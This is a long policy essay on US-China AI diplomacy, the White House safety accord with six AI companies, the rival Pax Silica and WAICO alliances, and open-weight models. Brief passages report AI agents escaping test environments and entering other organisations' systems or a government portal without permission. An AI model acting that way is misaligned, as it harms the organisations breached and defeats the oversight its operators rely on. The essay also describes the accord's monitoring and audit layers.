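It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it had not yet happened on 17 November, and that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments could count that conversation as the exchange. It would be a poor substitute for the technical session Bessent had described on 10 November, in which the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models (speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

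### Human control of weapons

After Shenzhen, the largest claims came from officials' remarks. BigGo Finance reports that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump said they had not discussed a specific definition of superintelligence. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

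The Chinese account is more cautious. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. But the agency's Russian-language version, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), attributes the sentence about AI to Xi alone. He said the two countries should step up coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention weapons in that sentence, and Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed.

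Read literally, Bessent's version goes far beyond the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Military decisions" would also cover a drone choosing a target or a ship's defences firing at a missile seconds from impact. A human could be "involved" by approving each shot, or merely by switching the system on hours earlier. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

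Verification would be harder still. Footage of a drone strike doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the target, and no military will let its rival inspect the computer records that would. Under the loosest reading of the promise, both armed forces could comply without changing anything they do.

### How an incident channel works

Commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They chose text because it gives the reader time to translate and think. The leaders could use the link to discuss anything but had no obligation to use it. During the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, they used it to explain what their fleets were doing in the Mediterranean.

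Under the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the superpowers also had to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which officials staff day and night. A 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Most messages were therefore routine, and staff on both sides knew how to handle one before anything went wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that American and Chinese officials likewise need a habit of talking before an emergency.

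An AI alert would have to pass through more hands than a nuclear one:

1. A company or agency notices that its model has done something dangerous outside its control.
2. It tells its government.
3. Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They send a message that identifies the affected systems and explains what they are doing about them.
5. The other government acknowledges the message, compares it with its own evidence and decides how to respond.

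The first two steps pose a new problem because governments control their own warheads, but companies run most frontier models. A government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about, and companies may hesitate to tell officials anything that could reach a foreign rival, since a useful warning might reveal what a model can do or which software flaw it exploited.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Suppose another such agent breaks into a Chinese ministry and, for illustration, that Chinese officials put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent before hearing from Washington. They also believe that the US government would send an alert after 80 percent of accidents and would send a false one to cover up 40 percent of attacks. The chance of an alert is then 0.7 ×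 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.68, and attacks account for 0.12 of that. An alert therefore lowers their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30 to about 18 percent. If no alert comes, the estimate rises to about 56 percent (0.18 ÷ 0.32).

One risk of a channel is that a government that doesn't report an accident will look guilty, even if it didn't know about the accident. The US government wouldn't know if a company failed to notice an accident or kept it quiet. Requiring companies to report accidents quickly to their own governments would probably help the channel as much as any agreement the two presidents sign.

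### Calls that nobody answers

The record of crisis communication between the United States and China is discouraging. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who did not take their calls. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 the Chinese government cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his counterpart.

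The equipment worked on these occasions. American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety device for when relations are at their worst. Chinese officials have often treated talks as something to grant or withdraw, and some worry that a reliable line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. An official in Beijing may also be unable to say anything until the leadership has settled its position, so not answering is the safest choice. The AI channel could have the same problems. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to handle Taiwan properly to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship.

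A channel also fails when the country that has an incident doesn't report it. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986, the Soviet government waited more than two days to announce it, and did so only after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. In response, governments adopted a convention that year requiring a country to notify any state that a nuclear accident might affect. AI accidents leave no fallout for other countries to detect, so a government could more easily conceal one.

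### What third countries lose

The argument for a compact depends on the leaders coming to fear accidents and outsiders as well as each other. The talks offer some support for this. Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries should "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and Bessent has spoken of shared risks. Teng, an expert interviewed by China Daily, lists AI-enabled crime and attacks by non-state groups among the areas where the two countries could cooperate.

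Both governments have also dismissed warnings about AI as serving the other's interests. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, the Chinese leadership described his warnings as "fearmongering" for America's benefit. Governments that think this way will suspect that any limit the other proposes is meant to gain an advantage, even if both sincerely fear an accident.

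On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. New US chip restrictions had just raised tensions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

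This weakens the compact argument less than it may seem to. Global governance would give countries like Brazil and Kenya a say, so two powers that meant to divide the technology between them would have good reason to avoid it. But Trump's reasoning also counts against a compact. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and a compact would have to restrain American companies as well as everyone else.

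Neither September text limits what AI a third country may buy, build or download. The third item on the Chinese list records that both leaders want Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, and the White House published the same position, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. In that case, the two powers jointly named a technology that another country may not have. They could have used that item, four places above the one on AI, as a model for a similar statement about AI.

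Third countries have no seat in the dialogue and get no warnings through the channel. If an American model damaged a bank in Nairobi, the channel would not require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. By contrast, the convention adopted after Chernobyl requires states to notify other countries that a nuclear accident may affect.

Limits on access could come later. Brookings lists questions the dialogue still has to settle, including how to treat open-source models, Chinese access to American models and the link to chip controls. If both governments decided that models able to find serious software flaws were too dangerous to release openly, a developer in Nairobi would lose free models it could otherwise have built on, and the two governments could honestly describe the rule as a safety measure. For now, the case meets only the first of the four tests for a compact, that both powers are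 parties. The agreements require so little that neither side has yet had much to gain by breaking them, so they provide almost no evidence of whether a real restraint would hold.

### A beginning or theatre

Some analysts see the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as a beginning. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that they suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Fudan University (2026) judged after the Beijing summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising. The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

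Sceptics point to the summits' limited results. The sociologist Junmin Wang called the May summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology (DigiChina, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the Washington summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). In Shenzhen the leaders held hands and briefly hugged, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

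Both supporters and sceptics of the channel can cite the nuclear precedent. The superpowers opened their hotline five years before countries began signing the NPT, so a modest channel can come before a serious agreement. But China's bomb and the Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany did much more than the hotline to produce the treaty, and the AI talks have had no comparable shock beyond Mythos. The sceptics have the stronger case so far, though a published definition of an incident, or a single awkward alert that one government sent and the other answered, would be good reason to reconsider.

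Staffing may matter more than either camp acknowledges. Bessent said in November that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). That personal relationship has produced quick agreements, but the Geneva talks did not continue after the presidency changed, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

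## The White House accord with six AI companies

On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed another agreement on AI, this time with executives of six American companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies promise to check their own most advanced models. If the AI race pushes those who control AI to make deals with one another, the first deals might well be made within a country, where the parties share a government.

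*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for the accord to a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at the state dinner for Xi. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Administration officials also contributed to the text, but the companies largely wrote the rules they promised the president they would follow.

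### Four layers of control

The accord fills about a page, plus signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out what each company has to do:

1. It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The monitoring covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company has to ensure that its models don't break into other systems.
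2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The clause about break-ins responds to recent events. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

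Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no penalties, and the September text had no deadlines. It says that turning the steps into law later may make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

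Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee.

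The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against. They have no deadline for finishing, and none of the dated commitments includes publishing their findings. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. American companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but since 2002 a public board has set standards for those auditors and inspected their work. The accord creates no such body. A board committee is also a weak check at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

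### A new name for AI

On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. The order uses the term for everything that US law calls AI, including programs that recommend films. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording and scope unless someone amends them.

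The order could matter more later if Congress adopts a legal definition that differs from the current one, because that could change which products and companies fall under federal AI law. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition, a period that ended on 28 November. Wiley also warns that federal terms could drift away from those in state laws and international standards. For now the main effect is confusion. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and a reader of the accord's title could easily think that the six companies had agreed on how to handle machines smarter than people.

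### Who signed

| Company | Chips | Data centres | Models | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customer | Mainly rents | Claude | None |
| Google | Designs its own | Owns, and rents to others | Gemini | None of its own |
| Meta | Designs some, buys most | Owns, mainly for itself | Llama and Muse | None |
| Nvidia | Designs and sells | Supplies their owners | Nemotron | None |
| OpenAI | Customer | Mainly rents | GPT | None |
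| SpaceX | Customer | Owns | Grok | Starlink |

SpaceX is on the list because it absorbed xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, signed the accord. All six companies develop models, and they include the leading American developers, the main chip designer and the main satellite operator.

The accord is much weaker on cloud services. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest cloud providers, had people at the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither signed. TSMC, ASML and the makers of high-bandwidth memory did not sign either, which is unsurprising for an agreement about model safety. A group that wanted to ration access to AI infrastructure would need nearly all of these companies.

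### Duties or advantages

As written, the accord imposes only duties on the six companies. It does not give them contracts, exempt them from any law or stop another company from building a frontier model. Microsoft and Amazon faced no announced penalty for staying out.

The signatories could still gain an advantage from their promise to meet regularly and develop safety standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, the signatories will have written rules that their competitors must follow. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose the internal team and the auditor cost $20 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that brings in $100 million. A law can avoid this by exempting small developers, as California did in September 2025 when it required only the largest ones to publish safety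 plans.

Signing may also help a company in its dealings with prosecutors. The Justice Department has published guidance on how it will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026). American prosecutors are usually more lenient with a company whose programme works. A signatory could cite its four layers as evidence, but so could any other company that had built them.

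A separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models gives more cause for suspicion. The government set it up under an executive order of 2 June 2026 and has kept its terms confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework and objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Such secrecy puts new developers at a disadvantage because they can't read the terms, while companies inside the process learn what officials want.

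OpenAI had openly proposed a bargain of this kind in March 2025, when it suggested in a submission to the White House that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws in return. The accord contains no such relief, but the companies would get it if Congress wrote the four layers into law and overrode state AI laws in the same bill.

### The race as an argument in Washington

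American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation long before the accord. When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any call to break up Facebook, that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, helps fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that began in August 2025 with over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.

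The Trump administration reasons similarly. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan treats winning the race as a national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

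Companies have also cited the race when asking for government support. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in a year and the United States only 51. It asked the government to extend a chip-factory tax credit to AI data centres. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes orders to speed up permits for data centres and to promote exports of American AI. Any qualifying company can use the faster permits, but only a few can afford to build the largest data centres, so most of the benefit goes to them. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

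The argument that the US must beat China doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, although supporters had said it was necessary to win the race. Many Republicans would also have opposed new rules even if nobody had mentioned China. The argument probably influenced the form of the accord more than it helped bring the accord about. Escaped models and public fear created demand for a response, and the administration, which saw regulation as a handicap, chose self-policing.

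Gilad Abiri, a law professor, attacks the claim in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues that governments are giving up safety rules for three benefits they won't get: a lasting lead, faster innovation and national security. As evidence that a lead won't last, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He argues that clear rules can help innovation by attracting investment and reducing fear of lawsuits, and that unregulated AI harms security because it gives enemies dangerous tools and may produce systems that nobody can control.

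Those who believe in the rivalry can use his first point to argue the opposite, that if the gap is small, even a short delay could end the American lead. But that depends on the length of the delay. If a safety rule held back every American release by one month while developers kept working on the next model, the delays wouldn't add up, and the whole schedule would slip by only a month. With an American lead of three to fourteen months, the rule would use up between a fourteenth and a third of it. That is a real loss, though much smaller than the word "disastrous" suggests.

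Believing in the rivalry doesn't require opposing regulation either. Amodei has argued for years that democracies must stay ahead of China, and he wants stricter chip controls and stricter rules for developers, including his own company. Huang uses the race to argue for selling chips to China, so that its developers keep using American technology. Lobbyists can clearly use the race to argue for very different policies, but that doesn't mean the race isn't real.

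### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is largely an American story. He accepts that ordinary technological competition is real, but distinguishes it from a race to build a system that would give its owner a decisive advantage. American companies and commentators talk constantly about such a race, but he finds little sign that the Chinese government has organised its policy around it. He worries that the story could come true if Chinese leaders conclude they must race because the Americans are.

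Chinese policy fits fairly well with the view that Beijing does not expect superintelligence to decide the future within a few years. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and targets 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Chinese AI companies' low spending on data centres also fits this view. Stronger evidence is that Beijing left hundreds of thousands of powerful H200 chips in Hong Kong to protect its domestic chipmakers, which a government expecting superintelligence that soon would be unlikely to do.

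There is also evidence against him. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says his company is aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most intellectual work, and Alibaba's chief executive called superintelligence the ultimate goal in September 2025. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AI institute in Beijing, urged the government to pursue AGI as it had once pursued nuclear weapons and a satellite. Low spending may partly reflect a shortage of chips, and secret programmes would not appear in published plans.

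Most of this evidence concerns companies and individual scientists, while Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is mainly about the state. He seems to be right about Beijing's priorities up to 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos has since alarmed officials there, which could change those priorities. This matters to the compact argument because Beijing's priorities affect what China would want from a deal. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories has less reason to make concessions for a mutual halt at the frontier, though it would also give up less by agreeing to one.

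### How Beijing directs its companies

The Chinese government assigns AI work to its companies without waiting for them to draft an accord. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named a "national team" and gave each member a field: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. The companies were to build platforms that smaller firms could use.

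The Chinese government's methods differ by layer. For chips, it is an investor and a customer. The third phase of its main semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and in 2025 officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove any foreign ones from sites less than 30 percent complete. For cloud services, the government chose eight regions as national computing hubs in 2022, and foreign providers can operate only through Chinese partners. For models, a rule of August 2023 requires developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. Despite this rule, Chinese developers have stayed within months of their American competitors, which face nothing as strict at home.

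State direction can slow companies down. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei chips, the *Financial Times* reported. The attempt failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late. Chinese companies also have their own interests, as their demand for smuggled chips shows. But they can't refuse the state as Microsoft and Amazon did when they declined to sign Trump's accord.

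### Deals at home and deals abroad

The White House accord is not a compact, because China is not a party to it and it doesn't limit what outsiders can buy or build. Chinese state direction is closer to a compact because it keeps foreign chips, cloud providers and unregistered models out of the Chinese market, but the state imposes it and no rival power has agreed to it.

Both countries' governments had earlier reached looser understandings with leading AI companies at home. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed similar commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. The two governments did not establish their dialogue and incident channel with each other until September 2026, and neither arrangement restrains companies.

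Racing probably doesn't explain the order. Canada, which is not considered a contender for AI supremacy, got its own companies to sign a voluntary code in September 2023. A government can reach an agreement more easily with companies under its own laws than with a rival state. Chinese and American companies have even made the same commitments without their governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Eight months later, the US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist.

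## Rival supply alliances and open-weight models

Both governments have also been recruiting partners abroad. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition of chip suppliers, mineral producers and investors. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Chinese companies release models that anyone can download for free. This competition for partners suggests that neither power intends to shut everyone else out. But a country that accepts one offer may lose the other, and American officials have begun to insist that countries choose between them.

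### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, when seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Ten joined at a summit in June, and Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Kazakhstan and the European Union among them.

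Together the members cover most of the supply chain from mines to data centres. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's silicon wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

| Members | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, cloud services, frontier models |
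| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and other chipmaking materials |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory |
| Australia, Chile, Argentina, Kazakhstan | Minerals |
| Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Investment money and energy |
| India | Engineers and a large market |
| Panama | The canal and its ports |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little, using the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor". They intend to depend less on unreliable suppliers, cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology, and try to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that none of this is legally binding. A separate AI Opportunity Statement commits its 35 signatories to pro-growth policies over strict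 regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean describes the coalition as a hub-and-spoke system in which each partner makes its own agreements with the United States. Bean supports the coalition but finds few tangible results. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had spent any of it (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Even the full amount would be about one four-thousandth of what companies worldwide expected to spend on AI computing in 2026.

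A planned cargo system in Panama, with up to $50 million in American aid, may matter more. It would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify risky ones. Bean points out that tracking goods in real time could also help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. Pax Silica now has no way to check where chips go, and the system would provide one if it works.

### The San Francisco Declaration

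In mid-November 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that nine governments had agreed to protect AI supply chains: the United States, Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, India, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The agreement is the San Francisco Declaration, a second Pax Silica text, which existing members signed at a retreat on 15 November. The State Department's list of signatories, in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), also includes Singapore.

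The signatories agreed on what they want to protect. They name two classes of assets:

- sensitive technologies, which include materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment as well as finished chips
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, power networks and communications systems

They also proposed five working groups, including one on security. According to Open Magazine, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, argued that no government can protect a chip alone because one country may design it, another may build the equipment to make it, and a third may ship it.

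The declaration contains no common list of controlled products and no binding limits on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). This is the main difference from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members hold one another to the same export rules. A Japanese company can therefore still sell China whatever Japanese law allows. A working group could draft a common list later, but some European governments already worry that the American rules are too broad.

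A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles in AI. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, warns that excluding China will raise costs and make the members' own companies lose customers. The warning about costs is fair, though China's government excludes foreign chips from its own market for much the same reasons that the members exclude China.

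Pax Silica fails the first question for a compact because China is its target. The signing came four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen to discuss AI guardrails. American officials were evidently willing to discuss accidents with China while organising other countries to depend on it less.

### What a partner pays for American chips

Pax Silica's promise of access includes no quantities, prices or dates. Actual access depends on US export rules and on deals with individual governments. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states and Central Asia, among other places. The November 2026 rule extended the requirement to five more countries and to any data centre with large Chinese customers, wherever it is.

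The Gulf deals show the terms most clearly. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run the computing. In return, the Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own. The Commerce Department still took until November to approve the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company.

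In exchange, the Emirates provided money, excluded Chinese suppliers and gave American operators a role. Few countries could offer as much. Most can rent computing power from an American cloud provider without negotiations between governments, but they have no chips of their own if the provider closes their account. The Trump administration also promotes exports of packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications. These packages are convenient for countries with few engineers, but make them dependent on American companies for every layer.

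### What China offers

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation body, WAICO, in July 2025. A year later, China brought 29 countries together in Shanghai to found it, according to Caixin Global. The AI partnerships with 28 countries announced in Shanghai that month are probably with the same group, minus China. WAICO is aimed at the poorer countries of the Global South, and Xi presented it as part of an order in which "no country should dominate". Caixin's commentator sees WAICO as China's own bid to lead.

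China cannot match the American offer in chips, but it can supply models. Huawei's chip output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and Chinese developers want all of it. A ministry in Nairobi can download a model from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, and run it on its own machines without an account, a licence from Beijing or membership of WAICO. The offer is generous, but it gives China's government little control, because it can't withdraw the models from a country that later displeases it.

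### Singapore between the two

Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. According to Caixin Global, the Trump administration assured it in May 2026 that membership did not oblige it to choose between the United States and China. In August, however, Singapore was told by letter to choose between them.

Reuters confirms the August demand, at least in draft. Its report, republished in AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), cites an American official and an internal document. The US government was preparing to warn dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's. Signing was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to the draft quoted in CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). Only Caixin Global reports the May assurance or says that Singapore received the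 letter.

The assurance is plausible, because American officials had been saying similar things in public. At the launch, the State Department said that Pax Silica was "not about isolating others" (Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). As late as June, Helberg called it "very flexible" and "a two-way street" in an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026). WAICO's founding in July probably changed their thinking. The Business Times' *‘Can’t have it both ways’* (2026) describes the aim of the new policy as starving China of resources for the AI race, at a time when Chinese open-weight models were gaining on American ones.

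The draft that Reuters saw threatens only countries that join China's organisation. A government can easily decline to join while its companies go on using Chinese models. Caixin's commentator argues that Singapore can't comply because banning Chinese models would damage its economy and wouldn't work anyway, but the draft doesn't require such a ban.

Singapore seems to have found a middle position between the two demands. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration. Six days later, at the end of a visit to China, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore wanted to stay open to American, Chinese and other technology, as Yew reports in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (2026). Singapore and China agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI. Wong also cautioned against a "G3" world order run by the United States, China and Russia, whose leaders had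 just held a summit.

The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that Malaysia is also determined to stay neutral. Kazakhstan would be a harder test of the American threat, since it joined both organisations within three weeks. If it stays in both, other governments will conclude that the threat was a bluff.

### Why free models break a compact

Suppose the United States and China agreed that only approved customers could use models above a certain capability. The US government could enforce this on its side fairly easily, because American frontier models mostly stay on their developers' servers. But if a Chinese company then published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could download it within a day. The American restrictions would no longer keep that capability from anyone, and American companies would lose customers.

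A seller who breaks a chip agreement by shipping 10,000 chips gives outsiders only those chips, but a single published model is available to everyone. The two powers could also resume withholding chips after a breach, but they can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied. In the repeated game described for nuclear suppliers, each side keeps to the agreement because it fears losing future cooperation. But a single released model would destroy most of what an agreement on models protects, up to that model's level of capability. A careless company or a thief could cause this without either power intending it.

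Outsiders can also improve the models they download. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official open-weight releases with versions that other developers had trained further for particular tasks. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly equalled or beat the originals, although the advantage shrank as models got larger. If new releases stopped, outsiders would progress more slowly, but they could keep improving the models they already had.

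Neither government is trying to halt open-weight releases. Xi called for open-source development at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Nvidia and other American companies argue that the United States needs widely used open models to stay ahead, and the US Department of Energy has its own open-models initiative. A compact would require the two countries to withhold the technology, but they are competing to give it away.

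Companies could still withhold the weights of their best models without any agreement. Alibaba published the weights of much of its Qwen family but withheld those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it came out in 2025. Once a developer catches up with the leaders, it has less need to attract users with free downloads, and it loses more by offering them. Chinese companies may therefore keep releasing their best models openly only while they are behind.

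### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag of three to fourteen months on Epoch AI's index is a fair guide to how far open models trail closed ones. Some studies find a smaller gap. Jin and colleagues, for example, quote a Stanford estimate that the difference between open and closed models shrank from 8 percent to 1.7 percent on some benchmarks. But that estimate dates from early 2025, and months are a better measure than benchmark scores, which can't differ much when every good model scores above 90 percent.

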